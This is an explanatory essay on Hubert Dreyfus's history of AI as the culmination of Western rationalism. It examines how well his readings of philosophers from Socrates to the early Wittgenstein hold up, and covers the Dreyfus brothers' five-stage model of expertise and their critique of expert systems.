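# Hubert Dreyfus's history of AI as the end point of Western rationalism

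## What Dreyfus claimed about AI and Western philosophy

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later at the University of California, Berkeley. He is best known for his criticism of artificial intelligence. As part of that criticism, he argued that the AI research of his day was the last stage of a philosophical tradition more than two thousand years old. In his account, the tradition began when Socrates asked supposed experts for the rule behind their judgements, and it ran through Plato, Hobbes, Descartes and Leibniz to the early work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. AI researchers then built the tradition's picture of the mind into programs, and Dreyfus took the programs' difficulties as evidence against that picture.

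Dreyfus had in mind symbolic AI, in which a program represents the world in explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules. An early example is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. The program compares a description of the present state with a description of the goal, picks out a difference, applies an operation that reduces differences of that kind, and repeats. Its designers explained the method with an everyday example, which Dreyfus quotes at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A parent wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which his car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he can reach the shop by telephone.

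Newell and Simon later generalised the approach into the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that manipulating symbols by rules is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote them as explaining that "sufficient" means a large enough system of this kind can be organised to show general intelligence, and "necessary" means anything intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be such a system. That includes people, so the hypothesis is a plan for engineers and also a theory of the human mind, which a philosopher could assess.

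In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus described how he became involved with AI. In the 1960s he was teaching a course at MIT on Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who held that people mostly deal with things by using them in familiar situations, and only secondarily by contemplating facts about them. Students from the AI laboratory told him that philosophers had spent two thousand years in their armchairs without understanding intelligence, and that the laboratory was now succeeding. In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California where his brother Stuart worked as a computer specialist (Brey, 2001), invited him to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. Dreyfus recalled being surprised to find that the researchers had absorbed a good deal of philosophy and, without realising it, were "turning rationalist philosophy into a research program".

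Dreyfus's 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, grew out of a talk he gave there in August 1964. It compared the field to alchemy, whose practitioners had such early success in distilling quicksilver that they spent centuries trying to make gold the same way. Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously, as did Seymour Papert, who helped run the MIT laboratory. In a 1968 memo, available online at The Daily Papert as *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert complained that Dreyfus got the facts about programs "almost always wrong", not that he brought metaphysics into engineering.

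### Rationalism in Dreyfus's sense

Dreyfus used "rationalist" to mean anyone who thinks that intelligent action rests on rules applied to context-free elements, which are features that stay the same whatever the situation. Textbooks usually define rationalism differently, by contrasting rationalists such as Descartes and Leibniz, who look to reason as the chief source of knowledge, with empiricists such as Locke and Hume, who look to the senses. Textbooks tend to put Hobbes with the empiricists, but he counts as a rationalist on Dreyfus's definition because he thought of reasoning as calculation.

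Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that the rationalist tradition takes understanding a domain to consist in having a theory of it, and that a theory relates objective, context-free elements to one another. On this view, people can have a theory without being aware of it, so a chess master who denies following rules may be following them unconsciously. Asking experts what they do therefore cannot directly settle whether they follow rules.

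Dreyfus used the phrase "stand near me" in the 1965 report to show what he thought such a theory would miss. The phrase means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, for whom it might mean a mile away. A rationalist has to suppose that the hearer, or some process inside the hearer, identifies features of the situation and applies a rule for interpreting "near". Dreyfus replied that people understand what the phrase requires from their goals and surroundings, and only as precisely as the occasion demands. A rule would have to mention more and more features, with no obvious end.

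Dreyfus's argument does not rule out thinking machines. In 1972 he allowed that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent. He objected to the idea of producing intelligence by formalising what people know. In their 1988 paper, he and Stuart distinguished symbolic AI from neural networks, which they traced to neuroscience rather than philosophy. Neural networks are systems of simple connected units that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. Today's large language models are neural networks, so the historical claim does not cover them as it stands.

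### Heidegger and the end of philosophy

Dreyfus drew on Heidegger to argue that AI was tied to Western philosophy by more than descent. He needed this closer tie for AI's fate to count against the whole tradition, since many sciences descend from philosophy and nobody thinks a failed research programme in chemistry refutes Aristotle.

When its history reaches the digital computer, the introduction to *What Computers Can't Do* credits Heidegger with seeing cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication in machines and living things, as "the culmination of the philosophical tradition". Dreyfus's note cites the French text, published in 1966, of Heidegger's essay on the end of philosophy and the task of thinking. In the passage Dreyfus translates, Heidegger writes that philosophy has ended in the present epoch and has found its place in a scientific view whose fundamental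 character is cybernetic.

Heidegger used "end" to mean completion, the point at which philosophy has become what it was developing into. In Joan Stambaugh's translation, reproduced on the Hyperlogos web page *GA14*, he calls cybernetics the "new fundamental science" that will soon guide all the others, and describes philosophy's development into independent sciences as its "legitimate completion". The introduction to Stambaugh's translation of Heidegger's *On Time and Being* (1977) stresses that the end of philosophy is not the end of thinking.

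If AI is a culmination in this sense, it shows what Western philosophers had wanted all along, and its results reflect on their tradition in a way that the results of an ordinary offshoot would not. But Dreyfus changed the thesis he borrowed. Heidegger was writing about the sciences at large, and he described cybernetics as a theory of steering the planning and arrangement of human labour, which is very different from writing programs that prove theorems. Completion in his sense also cannot fail, and a cybernetics that worked perfectly would only complete philosophy more thoroughly. Dreyfus, by contrast, called AI researchers the "last metaphysicians", who were staking everything on the possibility of formalising human behaviour. If they could program reason into a computer, they would confirm an understanding of human nature that Western thinkers had been groping towards for two thousand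 years, and if they failed, that understanding would have to be abandoned. The idea that an experiment could decide the question is Dreyfus's own and cannot rest on Heidegger's authority.

### How the story changed

Dreyfus's 2007 recollection gives the impression that he saw the lineage as soon as he read Newell and Simon, but his 1965 report traces a different one. In it he attacks what he calls the associationist assumption, that thinking must be analysable into simple determinate operations, and follows it from the Roman poet Lucretius through Descartes and Hume to nineteenth-century stimulus-response psychology. Socrates, Plato, Hobbes and Leibniz do not appear. Dreyfus calls machines "perfect Cartesians" because they can handle only clear and distinct pieces of information, but he also draws support from Descartes's argument that no machine could have enough separate arrangements of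 its parts to cope with every situation in life.

The report already ends by calling recent AI a crucial experiment that disconfirms the associationist assumption, which it labels a "Humean hypothesis". Seven years later, Dreyfus reused the sentence almost word for word in the book but changed the assumption. He now said AI disconfirmed the "traditional assumption" that reason consists of rule-governed operations on situation-free elements, and he replaced "Humean hypothesis" with "metaphysical demand". The book identifies four assumptions instead of the report's one. The most far-reaching is the ontological assumption, the belief that everything relevant to intelligence can be analysed into independent, determinate facts.

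So Dreyfus published the argument from AI's failures before he traced AI's ancestry to the Greeks. That order does not make the ancestry wrong. A RAND paper on the state of a technical field gave him little occasion to discuss Plato, and he may well have already had the connection in mind. But the list he gave in 2007 is weak evidence of what he noticed in 1963. The rewriting also shows how easily the same verdict can be applied to different doctrines. If AI's troubles count against the idea that thought breaks down into discrete steps, they count against Hume as much as against Plato.

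The 1972 introduction, the version most readers know, runs from Socrates to Alan Turing and describes the gradual removal of human judgement. Socrates asks Euthyphro what makes all pious actions pious. He wants what computer scientists call an effective procedure, a set of rules that fixes at every moment what to do. Plato extends the demand from morals to all knowledge, but his rules still need a person who understands their terms, and a machine has no such person to interpret them. Hobbes removes this need by treating thought as an operation on the form of symbols, regardless of their meaning, and Leibniz sets out to find the symbols. George Boole supplies an algebra of logic, Charles Babbage designs a machine that could have run it, and Turing proposes a test of success. The remaining problem was to find rules for ordinary intelligent activity. Newell and Simon seemed to have solved it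 with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work.

Dreyfus does not equate this tradition with all of Western thought. In his account, Aristotle objects that applying a rule to a particular case takes perception, and the book's epigraph is a passage from Pascal about people who judge rightly without being able to demonstrate their principles.

In 1972 Dreyfus presented Socrates as the first to voice the vision of reducing reasoning to calculation. The Dreyfus brothers' 1984 paper, *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, makes him a knowledge engineer, the person who questions experts and turns their answers into rules for an expert system, a program that applies such rules in a narrow field like medical diagnosis. Dreyfus was more careful in later papers. In *The socratic and platonic basis of cognitivism* (Dreyfus, 1988), Socrates assumes only that intelligence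 rests on principles, and Plato adds the requirement that the principles be strict rules, free of any background understanding that people take for granted. *Socratic and platonic sources of cognitivism* (Dreyfus, 1991) retells this history but leaves open whether Socrates is to blame for cognitivism, the view that all mental activity resembles thinking through a problem, and calls its own excursion into the history of philosophy "tentative". The later account is a real retreat from the 1972 claim, and an improvement, because a person can have principles and still need judgement to apply them.

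Dreyfus also changed his account of where the tradition culminates. In the 1972 introduction, it culminates in the computer. In a winter 1988 paper, Dreyfus and Dreyfus instead have classical rationalism culminate in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, which describes the world as a totality of independent facts that the mind pictures element by element. Newell and Simon then turn that vision into an empirical claim. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also say that "all of Western philosophy" stands behind symbolic AI, because, as Heidegger had argued, philosophers from the start attended to facts in the world and passed over the everyday world in which people act. But only one branch, from Socrates through Plato, Descartes, Leibniz and Kant, goes on to require a theory of context-free elements, so trouble in symbolic AI bears much more directly on that branch than on Western philosophy as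 a whole.

By 2007, Dreyfus had dropped the Greeks from his short list of philosophers whose ideas AI drew on. The list starts with Hobbes and now includes Kant and Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic. The last name differs between versions of the paper. The *Philosophical Psychology* version credits the idea of logical atoms, the ultimate simple elements of facts, to Wittgenstein, while another version credits it to Bertrand Russell. The difference matters because the two names suit different arguments. Wittgenstein is the better choice for showing who stated the view most purely, but Russell is the better choice for showing who influenced AI, because Newell and Simon named him, along with Frege and Alfred North Whitehead, among the sources of their hypothesis.

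### Three claims that need different evidence

The history runs together three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others.

One of Dreyfus's claims is that the philosophers held the views he attributes to them. This has to be checked against each philosopher's texts. The hard cases are at the beginning of his history. A request for a definition there may or may not be a request for a rule, and Plato, as Dreyfus notes, ultimately relies on an intuition of basic concepts that no rule captures.

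Dreyfus also claimed that AI researchers inherited these views from philosophers. Resemblance between their ideas is not enough to establish this, because engineers with a machine that manipulates discrete symbols might have arrived at the idea of thought as symbol manipulation from the machine alone. Dreyfus's wording, that they learned from philosophers "directly and indirectly" and without realising it, is loose enough to fit almost any facts. A record of what the founders of AI read, whom they studied with and whom they cited would help test the claim.

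The last claim is that AI's failures count against the tradition. This holds only if the failures were real and lasting, and came from the assumption about rules and elements rather than from slow computers or poorly chosen rules. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who had worked on machine translation, suggested in his otherwise sympathetic preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book that slow progress might just be normal when the difficulties are great. Studies of how experts think are also relevant, since they could show whether people work by rules even if no program ever settled the question.

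Whether AI researchers inherited their theory of mind from philosophers matters less to this argument than Dreyfus's account suggests, because a program can test a theory that its author has never heard of. But the argument does require that the theory the program embodies match the one the philosophers held.

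## What the philosophers wrote, from Socrates to the early Wittgenstein

Dreyfus looked for two beliefs in the philosophers' texts: that rules suffice for intelligent behaviour, and that the world divides into simple elements. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he argues that the first belief requires the second. If everything competent speakers do follows rules, they must recognise when each rule applies. If they need another rule for that, they will need yet another to apply that one, and so on. Dreyfus takes this regress from Wittgenstein's later work. Since people can use language, the regress must stop somewhere. For Wittgenstein, it stops wherever the practical situation makes the meaning of the rule evident. A digital computer is not in a situation in that sense, so for a computer the regress can stop only at data that need no interpretation, such as holes in a punched card. Anyone who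 thinks rules are enough must therefore accept the ontological assumption, which is that the world divides into such data.

Dreyfus's clearest example of what is wrong with this view concerns John McCarthy, who directed AI research at Stanford. McCarthy wanted programs to reason from statements like "I am at home", and he defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at an instant. Dreyfus pointed out that a man can be at home while standing in his backyard, and can stand inside a house he owns without being at home if he hasn't moved his furniture in yet. Being at home depends on ownership and habits of living, which a list of physical positions can't capture.

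Every philosopher in Dreyfus's history wrote something that fits one of the two beliefs, but far fewer held both, and some argued explicitly that rules are not enough.

### Socrates and Plato

Dreyfus equates Socrates' demand in Plato's *Euthyphro* with a demand for an effective procedure. In Fowler's 1914 translation, Socrates asks for the one aspect that makes all holy acts holy, so that he can use it as a "model" and call holy whatever agrees with it. Someone still has to judge whether an act agrees with the model.

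The rest of the conversation counts more heavily against the equation. Euthyphro does offer a general test, that the holy is what is dear to the gods. When Socrates objects that the gods quarrel, he changes it to what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first answer, which defeats his definition. Even if the definition picked out every holy act and no others, which would be enough for a programmer who wanted to sort acts correctly, it would still fail because it does not explain what makes those acts holy.

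Reed (2012), in *Euthyphro's Elenchus Experience*, quotes a 1987 summary in which Dreyfus presents Euthyphro as an expert who will not reveal his "piety-recognizing heuristic" and instead offers mythical examples that everyone considers pious. This describes the dialogue poorly, since Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer, his relatives call the prosecution unholy, and Socrates says he finds the myths Euthyphro cites hard to accept. Reed's own objection is that Dreyfus treats Socrates' cross-examination as a failed interview with an expert, when its purpose is moral, to make people question themselves.

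Dreyfus cites two specialists on this question in his 1988 paper. Alexander Nehamas, in "Socratic Intellectualism", denies that Socrates thought people need a definition of a virtue before they can recognise any instance of it. On this kind of reading, they need one for disputed cases, such as the father's, and to justify a claim to expertise. Terence Irwin's *Plato's Moral Theory* (1977) gives Dreyfus more support. Irwin takes Socrates to treat virtue as a craft and to want definitions in terms that nobody disputes. Socrates tells Euthyphro that people settle disagreements about number by arithmetic and about size by measuring, but have no such way of settling what is right. In the *Protagoras* he goes further and imagines an art of measuring pleasures and pains that would be the salvation of human life. But Irwin also argues that Plato later gave up the hope of defining moral terms in observable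 ones. Dreyfus says that Socrates asked for principles and Plato turned them into strict rules, but if Irwin is right, Socrates came closer to strict rules than Plato did.

Dreyfus's remark that Plato denied knowledge to cooks has a sound basis in Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's translation, 1925). Socrates refuses to call cookery an art because cooks cannot explain the nature of what they use or the cause of its effects. Medicine passes the same test, he says, because doctors have investigated the patient's nature and the cause of what they do. Medicine is as practical as cooking, so Socrates is not dismissing practical skill. He wants practitioners to understand why their treatments work, and a doctor can understand that without having instructions that anyone could follow.

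Dreyfus links Plato to unconscious rules through the theory of recollection in the *Meno*. According to notes on a lecture by Dreyfus (1998), *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Plato thought that people have rules they forgot when the soul entered the body, and that philosophy recovers them. In the dialogue, Socrates asks an uneducated slave boy how to double the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy first doubles the side, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then tries three feet, which gives nine. He sees that the square on the diagonal has the right area only after more questions. If the theorem had been operating in him as an unconscious rule, he would not have got the answer wrong twice, even though Plato holds that the knowledge was in him all along. Plato also thinks better of success without such knowledge than Dreyfus's phrase "arbitrary fumbling" suggests. Later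 in the *Meno*, Socrates says that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa is as good a guide as a man who knows it.

Dreyfus later narrowed the claim himself. In 1972 he had already admitted that Plato's rules depend on a person who grasps their meaning. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus added that Plato's account "did not apply to everyday skills", only to fields such as mathematics and perhaps ethics, where people can have knowledge independent of experience. They credited Leibniz with extending it to everything else. This is a large concession, because it leaves Plato with no theory of the behaviour that gave AI most trouble.

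Plato's *Statesman* (Fowler's translation, 1925) raises a further difficulty, because Plato believes there is a science of ruling. Yet the visitor from Elea, who leads the discussion, says that people and actions differ so much that no science can lay down a simple rule for everything and for all time. He compares the law to a stubborn, ignorant man who allows no questions even when something better turns up. A doctor who leaves written instructions and comes home early will change them if the patient's condition calls for it, and would look ridiculous if he refused. Similarly, a ship's captain protects his crew "not by writing rules, but by making his science his law".

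A defender of Dreyfus could answer that the visitor objects only to simple, written rules, and that the doctor's science may contain a more complicated rule for each case. The visitor even says that law falls short because nobody can sit beside each person all his life and tell him exactly what to do, as if there were an exact answer to give. But he doesn't say in this passage that the answer comes from a rule, and his examples suggest that it comes from a person who understands the subject and looks at the case.

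Dreyfus gives little evidence that Plato believed in simple elements. His note cites a passage where Wittgenstein quotes Socrates from the *Theaetetus*. Socrates is reporting a theory he has heard from "some people", that everything consists of primary elements. He goes on to criticise the theory's claim that the elements are unknowable, but not the idea that there are elements.

Wallace Matson and Adam Leite replied directly to Dreyfus in *Socrates' Critique of Cognitivism* (1991). They accept that Socrates recognised something common to all instances of a virtue, but they deny that a checklist must be able to specify it, and they think judgement and insight remain essential. They also find in Plato a model of acquiring skill "amazingly similar" to Dreyfus's. The texts do not settle whether Plato agreed with Dreyfus to that extent, but they do show that he was not a straightforward opponent.

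Dreyfus presents Aristotle as the dissenter. In the passage he quotes from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says it is hard to find a formula for how far a person may go wrong before deserving blame, because such questions depend on the circumstances and "our only criterion is the perception". Earlier in the same work, Aristotle says that people must work out what suits the occasion, as they do in medicine and navigation. Plato uses the same two examples in the *Statesman*, so the contrast between them is weaker than Dreyfus makes it. Aristotle also invented the syllogism, the first system in which an argument's form settles its validity whatever its terms mean, so a history of formal reasoning might reasonably start with him. Matson and Leite note that Michael Wedin, in a 1988 book on Aristotle's psychology, placed him on the cognitivist side.

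### Hobbes and Descartes

Dreyfus credits Hobbes with being the first to make explicit "the syntactic conception of thought as calculation", and he quotes the line in *Leviathan* that reason "is nothing but reckoning". He leaves out the rest of the sentence, where Hobbes specifies that people reckon the consequences of "general names agreed upon for the marking and signifying of our thoughts". These names have meanings, and Hobbes insists that a reasoner must start from the definitions that fix them. He calls phrases like "round quadrangle" absurd because people who utter them conceive nothing but the sound. In *De Corpore* he even describes reckoning without words. A man who sees something far off has the idea of a body. When he comes closer and sees it move of its own accord, he adds the idea of life. When he hears it speak, he adds the idea of reason, and the sum is his idea of a man.

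Hobbes thought of reasoning as calculation, which is the main thing Dreyfus needs, but he meant calculation with ideas and meaningful names, so "purely syntactic" describes a computer better than it describes him. His view of practical skill falls between Dreyfus's and that of Dreyfus's opponents. *Leviathan* compares a naturally gifted fencer with another who has the same gift and also a science of where he can strike and be struck in every posture. Hobbes thinks both abilities are useful and calls the second infallible. He accepts that people can have skill without theory, but he expects theory to perfect it.

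Dreyfus found in Descartes the idea that knowledge is made of basic elements. *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* holds that the mind directly grasps simple natures, such as shape, extension, motion, doubt and existence, and builds all knowledge by combining them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe this accurately. But Descartes rejected the idea that rules could do the combining on their own. He wanted the reasoner to pay attention at each step, and in the same work he complains about logicians who prescribe forms of argument so reliable that reason can rest and still reach the right conclusion.

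Descartes's argument about machines in part five of the *Discourse on Method*, which Dreyfus had borrowed in 1965, follows from that view of reason. Descartes says that a machine could utter words, and might even cry out if someone touched it, but could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. It might do some things better than any human being but would fail at others, because each action would need its own arrangement of parts, whereas reason is a "universal instrument". The argument has aged badly as an engineering forecast, since a computer can run many programs without new parts and language models now hold conversations, but it is still decisive evidence that Descartes thought reason had a generality no mechanism could have.

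### Leibniz and the arithmetic of concepts

Dreyfus's reading of Leibniz is the best supported. In 1679 Leibniz worked out how to represent concepts as numbers and combine them by multiplication. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "man", being a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. "Every man is an animal" is true because the number for "man", 6, is divisible by the number for "animal", 2. "Every animal is a man" is false because 2 is not divisible by 6.

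Chains of reasoning work in the same way. If "Greek" has the number 30, which is 6 × 5, then every Greek is a man because 30 is divisible by 6, the number for "man". Since 6 is divisible by 2, the number for "animal", 30 is too, so every Greek is an animal. Anyone who can do long division can check the inference without knowing what "Greek" means. Simple concepts correspond to prime numbers and every complex concept has one set of prime factors, so the scheme expresses the ontological assumption in arithmetic.

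The scheme could not handle statements like "no animal is a stone". If "animal" is 2 and "stone" is 7, neither number divides the other. But the same is true of 2 and 3, the number for "rational", and some animals are rational. In other papers of 1679, Leibniz gave each concept a pair of numbers, a positive one for what it includes and a negative one for what it excludes. Two concepts then rule each other out if the positive number of one shares a factor with the negative number of the other. This repaired the logic, but he still did not have the true numbers for any real concept, and Dreyfus is fair in comparing him to a programmer announcing a program still to be written.

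Unlike Plato, Leibniz also treats practical skill as a kind of theory. He observes that the most important skills in the trades are still unwritten, and says that people could write them down, since practice is "just another theory more complex and particular". Dreyfus rightly quotes this remark more than once, because it is almost a definition of the view he was attacking, that the craftsman has a theory which is only longer and messier than the ones in books.

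Leibniz's account of contingent truths conflicts with this. Contingent truths are those that might have been otherwise, such as that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Leibniz held that in every truth the concept of the subject contains the predicate. A person can show this for a necessary truth in a finite number of steps, as when dividing 6 by 2. For a contingent truth the analysis goes on forever, like calculating the square root of two, and only God sees the whole connection at once. No human being or machine could settle such a question by completing the calculation, so "let us calculate" could never have ended every dispute. Leibniz thought that people would often have to reckon probabilities instead.

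This limits what Leibniz could hope to compute, but he still belongs in Dreyfus's history because an infinite analysis is still an analysis into elements. Leibniz believed that the world is structured in a way that suits calculation, but that no finite calculator could complete the analysis. His position is close to that of an AI researcher who blames lack of progress on the number of facts.

### Kant's regress

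Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, quotes the Dreyfus brothers' statement in *Mind over Machine* that Kant held that "all concepts are really rules". The *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) supports this reading. Kant says there that a concept always serves as a rule, and he calls the understanding the faculty of rules. The concept of a dog, for instance, gives the imagination a rule for outlining a four-footed animal without limiting it to any particular dog.

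A few pages before his example of the dog, however, Kant asks how people know whether a case falls under a rule. He says general logic cannot tell them, because it could only give another rule, and applying that rule would also take judgement. He concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot be taught. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still apply them badly, and Kant thinks examples help such people more than further rules.

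Dreyfus later used this regress against AI. Kant stated it more than 150 years before Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, and used it to show that rules presuppose something other than rules. Calling Kant a source of the view that intelligence is rule-following leaves out half of his account, the half that Dreyfus agreed with.

### Frege, Husserl and the *Tractatus*

Gottlob Frege's *Begriffsschrift* (1879) gave the tradition the formal language that Leibniz had only promised. Frege set out axioms and a rule of inference exact enough for a reader to check a proof line by line from the shapes of the formulas. But he was describing how to justify conclusions, and he objected strongly to treating logic as a description of how people think. His preface compares ordinary language to the eye and his notation to a microscope, which is sharper but far less versatile. Dreyfus makes much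 the same point at the end of his 1972 book, where he writes that microscopes are useless without "the selecting and interpreting eye".

Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, comes closer to a theory of mind that a programmer could use. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call him "the grandfather of AI". In their reading, when someone perceives an object, the mental act has a meaning, the noema, which contains strict rules about what else to expect of an object of that kind. They liken the noema to the frame, a data structure that Marvin Minsky of MIT proposed in 1973. A frame stores what is normally true of something such as a living room or a birthday party, and fills gaps with default assumptions. Husserl kept finding that his account had to include more of everyday understanding, and at seventy-five he called phenomenology an "infinite task".

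The parallel depends on a disputed interpretation of Husserl. Robert Sokolowski and John Drummond take the noema to be the object as someone experiences it, not a representation in the mind. If they are right, Husserl had no inner description for anyone to program. Lotz (2016) shares Dreyfus's interest in practical life, but in *Cognitivism and Practical Intentionality* he questions the usual contrast between a cognitivist Husserl and a pragmatic Heidegger.

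Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921) gives Dreyfus the purest statement of the ontological assumption. Wittgenstein writes in proposition 1.1 that the world is the totality of facts, not of things, and in 2.01 that an atomic fact is a combination of objects. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote him in 2.0124 as writing that if all objects are given, "thereby all atomic facts are given", but he wrote that all *possible* atomic facts are given. A complete list of objects would therefore determine which atomic facts are possible, but not which are actual. The misquotation does not harm their main point, since the world of the *Tractatus* still consists of independent facts made from simple parts.

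Wittgenstein thought logic required simple objects, but the *Tractatus* contains no example of one, and in his notebook for June 1915 he admitted that he kept speaking of them and was "unable to mention a single one". He also wrote little in the book about how minds work, and said that psychology is no closer to philosophy than any other science. He did say that everyday language depends on enormously complicated tacit conventions, which fits the idea of rules that people follow without knowing it.

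In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein rejected his earlier idea of simple objects. He asked what the simple parts of a chair are. They could be pieces of wood, molecules or atoms, and the question has no answer until someone says what kind of division they mean. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conclude that any choice of elements already reflects a purpose, so a search for purpose-free elements discards what makes elements useful. This is a strong objection to the *Tractatus*, but a weaker one against a programmer who picks elements for one job and does not claim that they are ultimate.

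### Assumptions and doctrines

Dreyfus could answer most of these objections by saying that he was tracing assumptions, not summarising each philosopher's whole system. The brothers' wording supports this reading, since they say that Descartes "had already assumed" that understanding works with representations and that Hobbes "had implicitly assumed" that its elements were formal. The answer works well for Descartes, who could deny that any machine would ever reason and still take it for granted that reasoning starts from simple natures. Later researchers could keep the simple natures and drop the denial. The answer also works for Leibniz, who still assumed basic elements even though he allowed for infinite analyses.

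But it does not help with Kant, who explicitly rejected the assumption in question, that rules can do without judgement. The same is true, a little less clearly, of the *Statesman*. Dreyfus counted Aristotle as a dissenter for saying that applying a formula requires perception. By that test Kant was also a dissenter, and so was Plato when he wrote about the doctor and the captain.

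## The 1984 paper: how experts think and how expert systems performed

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, by then a professor of operations research at Berkeley, tried to describe how practice develops the judgement that Kant thought nobody could teach. They published their account in *Technology in Society* in 1984 and reprinted it two years later. In the abstract of the reprint, *From Socrates to Expert Systems* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986), they trace the limits of expert systems to a mistake about expert understanding, the last of five stages people go through.

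The text that Dreyfus and Dreyfus later put online under the same title is a revision. It describes the millennium as three years away, so it dates from about 1997, and by then the brothers had added "Dangers" to "Limits" in the subtitle. Some of its remarks cannot date from 1984, such as the one that almost all the expert-system companies had gone out of business. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984), *Mindless Machines*, is a safer guide to what the brothers thought that year. It is a popular version of the argument, published in the magazine *The Sciences*.

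### From Socrates to Feigenbaum

The brothers' main target was Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped build some of the first expert systems and wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum held that experts combine textbook facts with heuristics they pick up in practice. But when a knowledge engineer suggested a rule, the expert would often agree and then add that anyone who had seen enough patients, rocks or chip designs would know it wasn't true after all. "At this point," Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote, "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases."

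Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare these interviews with Socrates' questioning of Euthyphro, who also answered with examples. Plato thought experts had forgotten their rules, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck explained in a similar way why their own experts could not state rules. In their account, people learning to tie their shoes think hard about each step, and later the knowledge is "compiled", a programmer's word for translating a program into a form the machine can run directly, so that it works without attention. In both explanations the expert still performs well, so the rules must still be there.

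The brothers agree that most adults start with rules, but they think experts stop using them and instead recognise thousands of special cases, as Feigenbaum feared. On this view, Euthyphro's examples were a good answer, and the brothers end the 1984 article by calling him "a true prophet after all".

This would explain why experts have trouble stating rules, but so would Plato's theory. The brothers therefore looked for further evidence in how people learn and how programs built from experts' rules performed.

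### The five stages

In the interview *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate* (Shields, Dorn and colleagues, 1996), Dreyfus credited the model of skill to his brother. The brothers usually illustrate it with learning to drive.

A novice gets rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience. A driving instructor might tell him to change into second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour. The rule depends only on speed, so the car stalls on a hill.

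An advanced beginner has seen enough examples to use cues that nobody can define exactly, such as the sound of a racing or straining engine, or the difference between a drunk driver and an impatient one. His instructor can now give him maxims that mention these cues, for example to shift up when the engine sounds as if it is racing.

By the third stage, competence, the driver notices more than he can deal with, so he chooses a plan and uses it to decide what to ignore. Leaving a motorway too fast, he considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, and then decides whether to brake. Because he chose the plan without a rule, he feels responsible for the result. The brothers think this involvement is necessary for further progress. A driver who reacts to a near miss by adopting a stricter rule will stay at this stage, while one who lets himself feel the fright without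 analysing it may go further.

A proficient driver approaching a wet bend feels, without working it out, that he is going too fast, but he still has to decide what to do, whereas an expert slows down without having to decide. Chess players likewise progress from adding up the values of the pieces to seeing the right move at once. The brothers class ordinary masters as proficient and only international masters and grandmasters as experts.

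The brothers support the model mainly by appealing to readers' own experience, as the psychologists and chess masters Gobet and Chassy complain in *Expertise and Intuition*. The model does have some direct support from Patricia Benner's interviews with nurses and observations of their work. It has also lasted best in medicine, and *Diagnosing intuition* (2025) notes that it is widely used to explain how clinicians acquire intuition. In the interview with Shields and colleagues, Dreyfus describes videos of paramedics giving resuscitation. He says competent paramedics mistook other competent ones for experts because they were following the same rules, and only experts could pick out the experts. He gives no numbers, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

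Gobet and Chassy raise two serious problems with the stage model. First, novices in physics attend to the concrete surface of a problem and experts to its abstract structure, which is the reverse of the move from abstract rules to concrete cases that the Dreyfus brothers describe. Second, the same person can be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another, as the brothers accept, which makes it difficult to assign a person as a whole to a single stage.

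### Why asking for rules might fail

Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that an expert who has to produce rules will recall the ones an instructor once taught him, which he no longer uses. They say knowledge engineers mistake these for forgotten rules that still guide his work. A computer can apply the instructor's rules faster and more accurately than any beginner, so the resulting program will beat beginners, but it will be competent at best. In his 1998 lecture, Hubert Dreyfus set the limit lower, at the novice or advanced beginner stage.

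This explanation doesn't fit Feigenbaum's interviews very well. His experts rejected rules that engineers proposed and mentioned exceptions, rather than reciting beginners' rules. An engineer could add those exceptions to the program. The brothers may be right that the exceptions never run out, but then the program fails because its list of them is incomplete, not because the expert has reverted to the rules he learned as a beginner.

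The brothers call the reasoning of the first three stages calculative rationality, in which the performer applies rules to separate features of a situation and improves the rules when they fail. The brothers recognise that experts also think when they have time, and call this deliberative rationality. An expert examines his own intuition critically, to test it and perhaps improve it, without replacing it with rules. For instance, he might worry about tunnel vision, where an early impression has coloured his reading of everything since. He can then look at the situation from another starting point, or ask a colleague who sees it differently.

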